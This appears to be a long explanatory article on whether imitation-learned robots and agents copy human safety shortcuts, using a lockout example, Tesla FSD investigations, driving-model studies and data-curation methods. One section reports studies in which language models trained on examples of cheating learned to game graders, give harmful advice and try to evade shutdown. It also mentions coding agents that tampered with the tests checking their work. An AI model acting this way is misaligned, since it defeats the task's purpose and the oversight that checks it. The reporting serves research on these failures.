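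Being recorded may not always make people more careful, either. One explanation that Pearl Global's workers heard was that the cameras were measuring their speed, and a worker who believes that has a reason to skip steps. Habits that everyone considers normal will probably stay in the footage, because nobody thinks to correct them.

### How often would a policy copy a shortcut?

A common way to train a policy by behaviour cloning is to minimise the following loss, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, also give in a weighted form:

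L = the average of −log π(a | o) over the demonstrations

Here o is what the policy observes, a is the action the person took, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The loss is low when the policy assigns a high probability to whatever the person did.

Now consider all the moments in the data that look the same to the policy. If people took action a in a share p(a | o) of them, the average loss at these moments is

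−Σ p(a | o) log π(a | o) = −Σ p(a | o) log p(a | o) + Σ p(a | o) log [p(a | o) / π(a | o)]

where each sum runs over the possible actions. The first sum on the right depends only on what people did, so training can't change it. The second is zero when π and p are equal, and positive whenever they differ. The loss is therefore lowest when π(a | o) = p(a | o). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy will choose each action as often as the demonstrators did.

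Take an invented example. A packing machine sometimes jams, and before reaching in to clear it, workers are supposed to lock it out. This means switching off the power and putting a padlock on the switch so that nobody can turn the machine back on. In 30% of the clips, the worker skips the lockout. Using natural logarithms, a policy that also skips it 30% of the time has a loss of

−0.3 log 0.3 − 0.7 log 0.7 = 0.61

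A much safer policy, which skips the lockout only 1% of the time, has a loss of

−0.3 log 0.01 − 0.7 log 0.99 = 1.39

Training would therefore push the safer policy towards skipping more often, because nothing in the formula identifies the lockout as a safety step.

What happens next depends on how the robot uses these probabilities. Some policies draw a random sample from them each time. Those trained with flow matching, such as the one by Li and colleagues, start from random noise and so can act differently in the same situation. If the robot skips the lockout with a probability of 0.3 at each jam, independently of what it did before, the probability of at least one skip in ten jams is

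1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

If workers took more care on camera, it would help less than one might expect. Even if being watched had halved the share of skipped lockouts from 30% to 15%, the probability of at least one skip in ten jams would still be 80%.

Another kind of policy always takes the most common action. Since 70% of the clips include the lockout, this policy would never skip it, and would be safer than the people it learned from. But the policy takes the most common action for the setting it is in, and that may vary. Suppose 800 of 1,000 clips come from the day shift, where workers skip the lockout 20% of the time, and 200 come from a rushed night shift, where they skip it 70% of the time. The overall share is still 30%. If the policy can recognise the night shift from the dark windows, it would never skip the lockout during the day, which is safer than what the day workers do, but it would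 skip it at every jam during the night, which is more dangerous than what the night workers do.

Curation can change these shares without anyone intending it. Locking out a machine takes time, so suppose that all the clips with a lockout are slow and all those without one are fast. A filter designed to remove hesitant or inefficient work keeps 90% of the fast clips and 50% of the slow ones. The new share of clips that skip the lockout is

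(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 = 0.44

A second company might buy the footage and apply a similar filter again.

| Invented training data | Clips that skip the lockout | Sampling policy: at least one skip in ten jams | Policy that takes the most common action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 30% | 97% | Never skips |
| After one filter | 44% | 99.7% | Never skips |
| After two filters | 58% | More than 99.9% | Always skips |

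The second filter makes skipping the lockout the majority choice, so a policy that had always locked out the machine would now never do so. The workers have not changed how they work, and neither company has looked at the lockout.

Gammelli and colleagues describe a more deliberate version of this filtering, in which developers rank demonstrations by a reward and train only on the best ones, or give better actions more weight in the loss. A reward that measures speed will favour the shortcut, while one that includes a penalty for skipping the lockout will favour the safe procedure. Someone has to know about the lockout to add that penalty.

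Experienced workers often reserve a risky shortcut for people who can handle it. At the factory Bernstein studied, one worker wanted to teach a newcomer to inspect two phones at once, but another objected that she was too new and might make mistakes. A policy trained on recordings of experienced workers would learn the shortcut whether or not the robot was skilled enough to use it safely.

### When the camera misses the reason

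So far, the example has assumed that workers who skip the lockout are taking a risk. Suppose instead that all the workers are careful. In 30% of the jams, an electrician has already cut the power at a panel in another room and told the worker, so the worker doesn't need to lock out the machine. In the other 70%, the power is on, and the worker always locks out the machine.

The camera can't see the panel, and the published recordings have no sound. To the policy, all the jams look the same, and people skip the lockout in 30% of them. A policy that samples its actions will therefore skip it 30% of the time, whether the power is on or off. The probability that it reaches into a machine with the power on is

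0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

No worker ever did this, but the robot would do it in about one jam in five. Over ten independent jams, it would have a 91% chance of doing it at least once. Removing careless workers from the training data would not solve the problem, because none of the workers were careless.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that popular imitation methods assume the learner can observe everything the expert used to make a decision. They developed a test for whether imitation is possible when that assumption is false. The test requires a diagram of what influences what, including the things nobody recorded. A developer who doesn't know that electricians sometimes cut the power from another room would leave that out of the diagram.

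The same problem arises in office work. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the example of an airline setting ticket prices. The people who choose the profit margins may know things that aren't in the airline's records, so a system trained to imitate their prices can't learn why they raised or lowered them.

Earlier events sometimes reveal the missing information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that a policy can use the history of a task to infer what the expert knew. If the worker had walked to the panel herself, a policy that remembered the previous five minutes might learn that the walk makes the lockout unnecessary. However, curation may have cut the walk from the recording. If a colleague switched off the power, the wearer's camera may have captured no evidence of it.

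A policy may also learn to respond to the wrong cue. Suppose the electrician usually leaves a tool trolley beside the machine after cutting the power. The policy could learn to skip the lockout whenever it sees a trolley. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, call this causal confusion, meaning that a policy responds to something that tends to accompany the expert's action but doesn't cause it. The policy would pass a test on more footage from the same factory, but it would reach into a live machine if someone had parked a trolley there for another reason.

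Pfrommer and colleagues found a way to identify some misleading clues by changing the situation at the start of a task, and tried it on two simple control problems. A factory could do something similar by parking the trolley beside a machine that still had power and recording what workers did. But this requires new recordings, and a developer who has bought a finished dataset usually can't go back to the factory.

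Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates people's goals from their behaviour and trains the robot to pursue them. This could help if the robot inferred that workers wanted to keep their hands safe. However, Gammelli and colleagues warn that many goals can explain the same behaviour. Workers who skip the lockout in a clip may care more about speed than safety, or they may care about both and know that the power is off.

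### Why the habit might not reach the robot

The lockout example is deliberately simple. It treats clearing a jam as one choice between two actions, but a real policy makes many small movements, and its errors can lead it to do things the workers never did, carefully or not.

Human recordings are also usually only part of the training. Suppose a developer combines the 30% of human clips that skip the lockout with robot demonstrations that always include it, and gives the human data a weight of 0.1, as Li and colleagues did. If jams are equally common in both sets and look the same to the policy, the share of skipped lockouts falls to

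(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 1) = 0.027

The probability that a sampling policy skips the lockout at least once in ten jams would then fall from 97% to 24%. The share could fall further if the developer uses human video only for pretraining and then trains the robot on enough careful demonstrations of clearing jams.

This works only for situations that the later training includes. A developer might teach a robot to pack boxes and never demonstrate a jam, because jams are rare and interrupt the recording. When one occurs, the robot may have to rely on what it learned from people in pretraining. Only tests on trained systems can show how much of a habit survives.

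Some habits will not transfer to robots because robots have different bodies. Cutting the fingertips off a glove makes no sense for a robot with metal fingers, and a robot may be unable to squeeze into the gap where a shunter stood.

But a robot's body could also prevent it from doing the safe part of a task while still allowing it to take the shortcut. Robots learn the path of a wrist from video much better than they learn finger movements and grip, so a robot trained on workers who always locked out the machine might fail to fit the padlock and then reach inside anyway.

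## Have trained systems picked up human shortcuts?

No published experiment appears to have trained a robot or agent on recordings of workers breaking known procedures and then counted how often it broke them too, so the evidence is indirect. Self-driving cars are the nearest case because they learn from recordings of human drivers and have to obey written rules, but nobody has shown that their violations come from copying people. The clearest proof that a system can learn to cheat from examples comes from language models, which are much further from physical work.

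### What a direct test would look like

A developer could test for copying with the packing machine that workers are supposed to lock out before they clear a jam. The developer would disconnect the machine from the power for safety, then record the same workers clearing jams with and without the lockout. Three policies would be trained on equal numbers of demonstrations, with the lockout missing from 0%, 30% and 60% of them. Each robot would then clear 200 jams. If the robots skipped the lockout about 0%, 30% and 60% of the time, that would be strong evidence that they were copying the workers. Two hundred jams would also be enough to show whether a robot skipped the lockout only half as often as the people in its demonstrations did.

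It is important to vary the share because a system can break a rule for other reasons, and each would leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Copying people | The system breaks the rule more often when more of its demonstrators did |
| Programming | The behaviour depends on a setting, and stops when engineers change it |
| Rewards for speed or finishing | The behaviour grows during training by trial and error, even if the demonstrators were careful |
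| Incompetence | The system breaks rules that its demonstrators kept, and does so less as it gets better at copying them |

These explanations can overlap. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* adds that a model may cheat on one task because it learned to cheat on others. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Nobody has run the lockout test, perhaps partly because research on safe imitation often treats the demonstrator as the standard. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) explains that a policy can become unsafe through learning errors, outside disturbances or unfamiliar situations, and that methods for reducing such errors make the policy safer only if the demonstrations were safe. *OSIL* (2026) uses unsafe examples to teach the policy what to avoid, but people have already identified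 those examples as undesirable, whereas nobody has marked the skipped checks in factory footage.

### Tesla's rolling stops and red lights

Some of Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs and exceeded speed limits, as many drivers do. In the best-known case, the cars did not learn this from people.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles (9 km) an hour when it detected no relevant traffic nearby. The company disabled the setting with a software update. Tesla's engineers had programmed this behavior and may well have had human drivers in mind, but the cars didn't learn it from recordings.

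In early 2024 Tesla began replacing much of FSD's hand-written driving code with a neural network trained end to end on video of human driving, meaning that the network goes from camera images to driving commands without engineers writing a rule for each situation. If most drivers in the training video roll through stop signs, behaviour cloning would push the network to do so too, unless Tesla chose its drivers carefully or corrected the habit later.

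In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into cars that had broken traffic laws while using FSD. NHTSA (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. It estimated that 2.88 million cars had the software. In most of the reports, a car drove into a junction against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. In others, a car went straight on from a turn-only lane.

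Copying human drivers is an unlikely explanation for the cars running red lights. At least some of them came to a complete stop before driving into the junction on red. An impatient person might speed up to beat a light, but would seldom stop for it and then set off into crossing traffic. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A habit learned from drivers all over the country would probably show up at many junctions, so repeated failures at one suggest that the software was misreading those particular lights. Copying is also unlikely to explain driving into oncoming traffic, which few people do on purpose.

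The network could still have learned the wrong cue from careful drivers. Drivers waiting at a red light often start moving at the same time as the cars beside them. A network might learn to follow those cars, and would then enter the junction on red when a green arrow was only for the turning lane. This would be an error of imitation, but not an inherited human shortcut. There is no public evidence that it happened.

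The investigation is not designed to settle the question. It covers every version of FSD, including older ones that relied more on hand-written code, so the 58 incidents are not limited to the end-to-end network. In a letter to Tesla that December, NHTSA (2025) asked what caused the violations and how the system detects and responds to traffic signals. It did not ask which drivers the system learned from or how often those drivers broke the law, though Tesla could mention its training data in its reply.

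In mid-January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for answering some questions to 23 February. Electrek listed the investigation as still running in March. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that the regulator and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the investigation. No recall, closure or move to a more advanced stage has been reported since. The FSD investigation that NHTSA upgraded in March 2026 is a separate one, about how the system copes with poor visibility.

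Speeding would be a better candidate for a copied habit, because so many people do it. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition asking NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis. The evidence is four incidents, none of them a crash, and the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Even if the taxis did speed, they may have missed the school-zone signs, or Tesla may have programmed them to allow some speed above the limit. Either would explain the speeding without the taxis having copied it from human drivers.

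A fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, is just as hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that driver assistance was on when a Model 3 drove through a stop sign, according to Tesla's own data. The report doesn't establish whether the driver was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot. The crash would also look much the same whether the car failed to detect the sign or had learned to ignore it.

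Tesla could find out more than any outsider by training one version of the network on data from drivers who always stop fully and another on data from ordinary drivers, then comparing the two in simulation.

### Breaking rules that the demonstrator kept

Researchers have measured rule violations in smaller driving models trained by imitation. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on about 1.65 million frames from recordings of real driving. The model uses half a second of video, the car's recent movements and its route to predict the path the car should take over the next five seconds.

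The team looked at occasions when the recorded driver stayed behind the stop line at a red light. In 7.3% of these, the model's predicted path crossed the line. The model can't have been copying that driver. It might have learned from other drivers in the data who ran red lights, but Sudhakar and colleagues give a simpler explanation. Most frames in a driving log show a car moving at a steady speed, and only about 1.5% show hard braking. Training reduces the average error, so a model can do well overall while predicting braking badly.

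They tried to correct this by giving more weight to braking and acceleration, and by training the model to identify the traffic light and the position of the stop line. The share of paths that crossed the line fell only slightly, to 6.8%. The model also stopped at green lights more often, in 3.9% of cases instead of 3.2%. Slightly more caution everywhere could explain both changes, even if the model had learned nothing more about traffic lights.

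This is good evidence of incompetence, but it doesn't measure how much the model copies bad driving, because it leaves out every occasion when the recorded driver crossed the line on red. A model that perfectly copied every red-light runner in the data would score 0%, the best possible result. To find inherited violations, the team would also have to count how often the drivers broke the rule and compare the model's rate with theirs.

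In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) checked a model against written rules from the UK Highway Code. They trained it on about 20,000 images from a driving simulator and tested it on about 3,600 more. For each test image, software worked out where the model's chosen action would take the car and whether that would break a rule on speed, following distance or giving way.

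The imitation-trained model passed 92.9% of the checks, but this average concealed some complete failures.

| Situation | Checks passed after imitation training |
|---|---|
| Safe speed on wet roads | 100% |
| Safe speed in poor visibility | 98.4% |
| Safe following distance | 75% to 87%, depending on conditions |
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% |
| Slowing down to give way to pedestrians | 0% |

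Dagda and colleagues attribute the failure on ice to the demonstrations, which they say do not always follow the traffic rules. If they are right, the model inherited an omission from its demonstrator, but that demonstrator was a computer program, not a person. The team describes the program as reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead, and doesn't mention it slowing down early for somebody waiting to cross. The model could have learned not to slow for pedestrians simply because the programmers had left that out.

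The model also may not have been copying the demonstrator faithfully. Before further training, its throttle setting differed from the demonstrator's by an average of 47% of the full range. The team then trained it with rewards for obeying the rules and for staying close to the demonstrator's actions. With the best of three training methods, the throttle error fell to 19% and the model passed every check on giving way. If most of its violations had come from copying, one would expect closer copying to produce more of them. However, the average error could hide larger differences in the pedestrian scenes.

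The result for ice is weaker still. The team says it collected the driving data in clear and rainy weather, and a separate AI model judged the road surface from the pictures, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet ones that this model mislabelled.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026), a set of simulated tests for obeying road signs, starts from the same general problem, that driving models usually learn traffic rules only implicitly, from demonstrations in which unusual cases are rare. A driver who obeys a sign may behave no differently from one who hasn't noticed it, for instance when the limit is 30 and traffic is moving at 20. A model could therefore learn the rules poorly even if every driver it learned from followed them.

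### What robots have copied

Robots can adopt a way of working that they could only have learned from people. For example, Kareer and colleagues' egg-packing robot began sorting eggs by colour. The rule was sensible, but the training process had no information about whether it was. If the same people had put cracked eggs in the carton instead of throwing them away, the robot would probably have learned to do that too.

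This is the closest robot evidence to the lockout test, but the people in the recordings sorted by colour every time, as instructed. A shortcut may appear in a small share of factory clips, mixed with the correct procedure. The robot also learned to add something to a task, while most shortcuts leave something out. When a robot omits a step, its behaviour doesn't show whether it copied the omission or never learned the step.

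Experiments with unskilled demonstrators are easier to misread. In the nut-placing test by Mandlekar and colleagues, adding inexperienced operators' demonstrations made a simple policy worse but improved one with memory. The simple policy's decline doesn't prove that the robot copied the operators' particular mistakes, because the greater variety of movements could have caused it instead. The improvement in the policy with memory shows that a robot doesn't necessarily pick up its operators' clumsiness.

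To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to connect a robot's behaviour to particular demonstrations. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, developed a way to estimate which training demonstrations contributed to a robot's later successes and failures. It can be used to identify which demonstrated strategies still work when the robot is in use, and to find accidental links between the scene and the demonstrated action. A strategy that worked well for the demonstrator might fail only when the robot tries it under new conditions, much as a mechanic's shortcut can be safe only with a mechanic's experience. But the strategies concern how to handle objects, and none breaks a workplace safety procedure.

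Some newer robots can copy a demonstration without further training. The system described in *JEDI* (2026) imitates a few demonstrations given to it while it is in use. The paper acknowledges that such a robot will also follow wrong or harmful demonstrations, and it measures how much control the demonstrations have by how often the robot follows them. It does not report a test with harmful ones. In a factory, one person's bad habit could matter far more than it would in a training set of thousands, because the robot might have only that person's three or four demonstrations to follow.

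A robot like this would also make the lockout test much easier to run, because researchers wouldn't have to train a new policy for each version. They could show it a demonstration with the lockout, have it clear some jams, then repeat the test with a demonstration that skips it. The result would show how readily this kind of robot copies an example, but not how much of a habit survives from pretraining on thousands of hours of video.

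### Language models trained to cheat

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the direct test on language models. They collected more than a thousand examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple computer functions, and trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to reproduce the cheating answers. This method, supervised fine-tuning, is essentially behaviour cloning with text. The training gave no rewards for speed or high scores, so the changes in the models came from the examples.

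A model might be asked to write an essay and told that a computer program will mark it by counting certain keywords. It could answer honestly, with a good essay that uses the keywords where they fit, or cheat by repeating them over and over. A model that had learned only this trick would stuff keywords into essays and otherwise behave normally.

Taylor and colleagues found that the models also cheated in ways that were not in the training examples, such as preferring graders who knew less and writing scoring rules that gave themselves the highest marks. GPT-4.1 also sometimes gave harmful advice or tried to evade shutdown, though the examples included neither. The variety of the examples may have helped the habit of cheating spread. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts 1,073 tasks of 35 types in the collection, including only 100 coding tasks.

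The spread had limits. In the discussion under *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, a post about the experiment, one of the researchers says that the models were less good at pursuing a score that rewarded them for avoiding something. On some questions they did worse than the original model. So they had not learned to exploit scoring systems in general. The results also varied a lot with the wording of the question.

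*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether training a model on cheating that does minor harm also makes it cheat when the harm would be serious. Its 8,993 tasks vary in how much harm cheating would do and whether anyone is overseeing the model. After the training, a model cheated successfully much more often on tasks where the harm would be serious. Another AI model had written the tasks, and human checkers found that 88% of those in which cheating was possible worked as intended, compared with only 64% of those in which it was impossible, so the results depend mainly on the first group.

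An office agent could learn a shortcut in a similar way. Suppose it is trained on recordings of a manager who approves small taxi claims without opening the receipts. The manager may check large invoices carefully, but if the recordings contain few of those, the agent could approve a $50,000 payment without opening the invoice. Nobody has tested this with recordings of real office work.

Anthropic found in 2025 that a model can learn to cheat without examples to imitate. Its researchers trained models on two sets of invented documents about reward hacking. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as often cheating, and the other as never cheating. Models trained on the first set became more likely to cheat. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the tests meant to check the model's code, but smaller effects sometimes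 remained. A robot that trains on factory video and then on careful demonstrations could likewise keep some of the shortcuts in the video, but language models and robots learn such different things in these stages that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why this may not carry over to physical work

Every example in *School of Reward Hacks* shows cheating. Factory footage shows mostly ordinary work, and many departures from the written procedure are sensible. A thousand cheating answers in a row are strong evidence that a model's developers want it to cheat. If a guard check appears in most clips but not all, the footage is instead evidence that doing the job either way is acceptable.

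The purpose is also much clearer in text than in video. The keyword request states both what the user wants and how the program will mark the response, so the text shows how the two differ. Video of a machinist who skips a guard check shows neither the rule nor the reason for breaking it. A policy could learn the movement without learning anything as general as "save time when nobody is checking", and the habit would then appear only on that machine or ones that look like it.

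Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about cheats and liars. Training on harmless cheating may bring out other bad behaviour because the model already associates the two. A policy trained only to predict hand movements has no obvious way to connect a missing guard check with a false expense claim. But developers often build VLAs from language models, and the driving models of both Sudhakar and Dagda contain one. Captions on a dataset could then link the movements to what the language model has learned about cheating. If annotators labelled clips "skips the safety check to save time", training on those clips might make the model more likely to cheat in other ways, as well as teaching it the movement. No experiment has tested this by comparing labelled and unlabelled shortcuts.

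Rewards, rather than human example, could explain cheating in ordinary software agents. Taylor and colleagues mention coding agents that learned during real training runs to overwrite or tamper with the tests that checked their work. These agents learned by trial and error and were rewarded when the tests passed, so they could have discovered the trick without seeing a person do it. An office agent trained first on employees' recordings and then with rewards for finishing tasks could learn the same shortcut at either stage, or learn it from the recordings and then have the rewards strengthen it.

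Coding researchers can catch this behaviour, whatever its source, by giving a model a task whose tests contradict its instructions, so that it can pass only by cheating. The tasks in *It's Just a Small Weapon* include an explicit order to stop if the tests are flawed, so a model that carries on and passes has broken a clear rule. British Rail's shunters faced a physical version of this problem when they could not couple wagons immediately without standing in a forbidden place.

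The method would be easiest to try on recorded work with an office agent. Researchers could train one agent on recordings of managers who always open the receipt and another on recordings of managers who often don't, then give both agents a claim with a receipt that won't open. Under the rule, the only correct action is to stop and ask for another copy.

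## Can unsafe habits be kept out of the training?

Developers can make unsafe habits rarer in a robot's training data, but no method tested so far would reliably remove one like reaching into a jammed machine without locking it out. HubEgo-100K's filters remove faces, private text and footage without hands, but they don't check whether anyone followed a safety rule, so someone would have to find any skipped lockouts before a developer could act on them.

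### Finding violations in footage

In *MonitorVLM-v2*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to check security-camera footage from an underground mine against 35 safety rules. The model receives three images taken over three seconds and outputs either the rule being broken or "no violation". When its confidence is low, it shows an inspector its three most likely answers. A person has to confirm every violation before the system records it.

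In a test on 862 clips, the model was right 69.8% of the time. It named the correct rule in 547 of the 732 clips that showed a violation, but reported a violation in 75 of the 130 clips that showed none. Four rounds of training on corrected examples from the mine raised its accuracy to 77.2%.

An inspector can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but an automatic filter would delete a good clip. Suppose 300 of 1,000 clips of jammed machines show someone skipping the lockout. At the error rates from the first test, a filter would remove 224 of the bad clips and 404 of the good ones. The share of skipped lockouts would fall only from 30% to 20%, and a policy that samples its actions would still have a 90% chance of skipping the lockout at least once in ten jams. Even without false alarms, the chance would be 64%, because the filter would still miss some bad clips. A real filter might do a little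 better, since the test counted a violation as missed if the model named the wrong rule.

In a four-month trial on ten of the mine's cameras, the system found 89 confirmed violations and the mine's inspectors found 32. The inspectors watched for 18 hours a day, but if violations were spread evenly over the day, the system would still have found about twice as many in the same hours. It caught all 18 cases of phone use and all 12 of missing helmets, both of which a single picture can show. It had more trouble with people who weren't holding a handrail, because they were far from the camera. Checking a lockout would be harder still, because the model gets only three seconds of video and the worker may have fitted the padlock several minutes earlier.

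These were fixed cameras with a view of the whole person. For head cameras, the closest test is *IndEgo* (2025), a dataset that 20 people recorded at an industrial research facility in Berlin. It includes 1,166 recordings of 25 tasks, some done correctly and others with labelled mistakes such as skipped steps and breaches of safety guidelines. The best model, an early-2025 version of Google's Gemini, found 48% of the mistakes, and only 36% of its flags were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but they would need to be much more accurate before a developer could let one delete clips without checking its choices.

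A better model cannot recover evidence that the camera never recorded. If an electrician cuts the power in another room, off camera, even a perfect reasoner could only estimate how likely it is that the power is off. *EgoSafe* (2026) uses 3,000 first-person clips to test whether models can work out hidden actions and their consequences from what is visible. The models described scenes well but did much worse when they had to deduce what had happened out of sight.

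A second camera helps a little. On ten of the *IndEgo* tasks, adding a fixed camera to the head camera raised Gemini's F1 score from 43 to 44. Adding sound to the head-camera video raised it from 38 to 41, though RoboCap-10k and HubEgo-100K both leave sound out. For a lockout, the machine's power log, matched to the time of the video, would be a better source. The factory could supply the log, but a developer who downloads RoboCap-10k doesn't know which factory to ask, so the check would have to happen before the collector releases the footage.

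### Choosing demonstrations by their effect

A developer can also judge demonstrations by their effect on the robot's behaviour. Influence functions estimate how much each demonstration changes a trained policy, without retraining the policy with each one left out in turn. Giving one demonstration slightly more weight in training would shift the policy towards it, making some of the robot's actions more likely and others less likely. Influence functions estimate this shift from gradients, the directions in which training on each demonstration changes the policy's adjustable numbers.

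Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used this to link demonstrations to success, in the work that became part of Agia's dissertation. They let the trained robot attempt the task many times and gave each attempt a score, R, of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of a demonstration, d, is then roughly

I(d) = the average of R(τ) × S(d, τ) over the test attempts

where τ is one attempt, and S(d, τ) is how much more likely the robot's actions in that attempt would become if d had more weight. A demonstration gets a high score if it encourages what the robot did when it succeeded or discourages what it did when it failed. The developer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again.

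In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up. The researchers then changed the bin's balance so that sliding no longer worked, a change the robot couldn't see. The original policy slid the bin every time and always failed. After the team used influence scores to select the demonstrations, the robot picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Methods that favoured smooth, consistent demonstrations had kept too many sliding demonstrations.

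Influence scores can also reveal a misleading cue, like the tool trolley that happens to stand beside machines with the power off. In another test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually had a white background. The policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even with a book on top, and succeeded 44% of the time. Removing the demonstrations responsible for this raised the success rate to 84%.

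People are not especially good at predicting which demonstrations will help. Agia and colleagues used demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues had collected from operators of different skill. A rival method kept more of the demonstrations that people had rated highly, but policies trained on its selection did no better, and often worse, than policies trained on demonstrations with high influence scores. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod, removing almost any demonstration, even a clumsy one, made the policy worse.

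In *CUPID*, though, success means only that the robot finished the task. Suppose a robot clears ten jams. In six it tries to fit the padlock, but it drops the padlock and gives up in three of them. In the other four it skips the lockout and clears the jam. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each demonstration have an influence of 1 on attempts like itself and 0 on the rest. A careful demonstration then scores

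(3 − 3) / 10 = 0

and one that skips the lockout scores 4/10 = 0.4. The method would throw out the careful demonstrations first, because the robot is bad at padlocks.

The same calculation could remove the shortcut if a person gave −1 to every attempt that skipped the lockout. The careless demonstrations would then score −0.4. Rating the robot's attempts would be much less work than checking all the human footage, since Agia and colleagues needed only 25 attempts for each of their real-robot tasks. But if the robot never encounters a jam during those attempts, the scores will contain no information about lockouts. Calculating influence for a whole dataset also takes about as much computation as training the policy, which would be expensive with 100,000 hours of video.

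Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, start from a small set of good examples instead. Their method, QoQ, compares the gradient of each training action with the gradients of the actions in those examples and scores the action by its closest match. It averages these scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. Given ten successful examples, QoQ almost perfectly separated 100 successful from 100 failed demonstrations of a simulated robot putting a can in a bin. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative. With a real robot grasping a banana, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%.

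QoQ might miss a skipped lockout even if an experienced mechanic supplied ten careful lockouts as the good examples. It averages over the actions a demonstration contains, so a missing action may barely lower its score, and a clip that otherwise matches the mechanic's movements could still score well. Lee and colleagues also tried subtracting a demonstration's similarity to failed attempts from its score, which improved a cabinet-opening robot. A developer could do the same with clips of skipped lockouts, but somebody would have to identify some first.

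### Scoring what the robot does

After training a policy by imitation, many developers improve it with a reward model, which scores the robot's behaviour from video. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can also use a reward model to choose between possible actions while the robot is working. If the model gives high scores to unsafe work, it could reinforce a habit that careful curation had almost removed.

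*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three reward models on videos of real robots that people had already scored from 0 to 100. ReWind had been trained on successful demonstrations and on artificial failures made by altering them. GVL used GPT-5 to judge the videos without any special training. Dopamine was a vision-language model further trained to estimate progress. For each pair of attempts at the same task, the researchers checked whether each model ranked the two in the same order as people had. Guessing would be right half the time.

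The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was to pick up and place an object. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. A reward model with 52% agreement is almost useless for teaching a robot to use a tool well, let alone safely.

All three models wrongly gave high scores to unsafe contact, poor work and shortcuts that only looked like finishing the task. In one video, the robot was told to lift a lid onto the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the bowl, and every model still scored it highly. In another, two of the models kept raising the score while nuts spilled outside the plate. Tian and colleagues argue that the models mainly recognise progress because they were trained on so few real robot failures.

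To test this explanation, they gave GVL examples of bad behaviour before using it to score new videos. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where a robot might grab the wrong object. Accuracy on tool use and pouring improved, by about 10%, only when the examples also included a score for each moment, showing where the reward should drop. The researchers had no such scores from people, so they used GVL to generate ten versions and kept one that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains might be smaller on a task whose failures nobody has recorded.

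The results suggest that what these models already know about accidents from the internet isn't enough, since GVL used GPT-5 and still overrated the robots. To the objection that cameras miss force and touch, Tian and colleagues reply that people couldn't feel the forces either, yet judged the same attempts better than the models did. That reply works for a spilled nut, but not for a power switch in another room, which a human judge couldn't see either.

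Critics might also prefer rewards based on explicit rules to learned rewards. The researchers doubt that anyone could write rules for everything that matters in an open-ended setting. A lockout is easier, because the rule "power off before the hand goes in" is short and a sensor can check it. Rules could therefore cover the few steps that must never be missed, and reward models could cover the rest.

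### Label the bad clips instead of deleting them

These results complicate curation. Deleting every clip of a skipped lockout keeps a policy that imitates all its training data from learning the mistake, but it also removes the examples a reward model needs to recognise it. Most public robot datasets contain almost only successes, and Tian and colleagues call on companies and laboratories to release their failure data too.

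*Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (Attarian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows that failures can also improve a robot directly. It compares ordinary further training, which copies successful attempts, with steering, which leaves the policy unchanged and adds a second network called a critic. The critic estimates whether an action will lead to success and nudges the robot towards better ones. With 500 successful attempts at each simulated task, the two approaches worked about equally well. When the 500 included failures, steering did better, and adding 1,000 failures to the original successes improved it further. Tests on four real tasks gave similar results, except that a critic trained only on successes brought no benefit.

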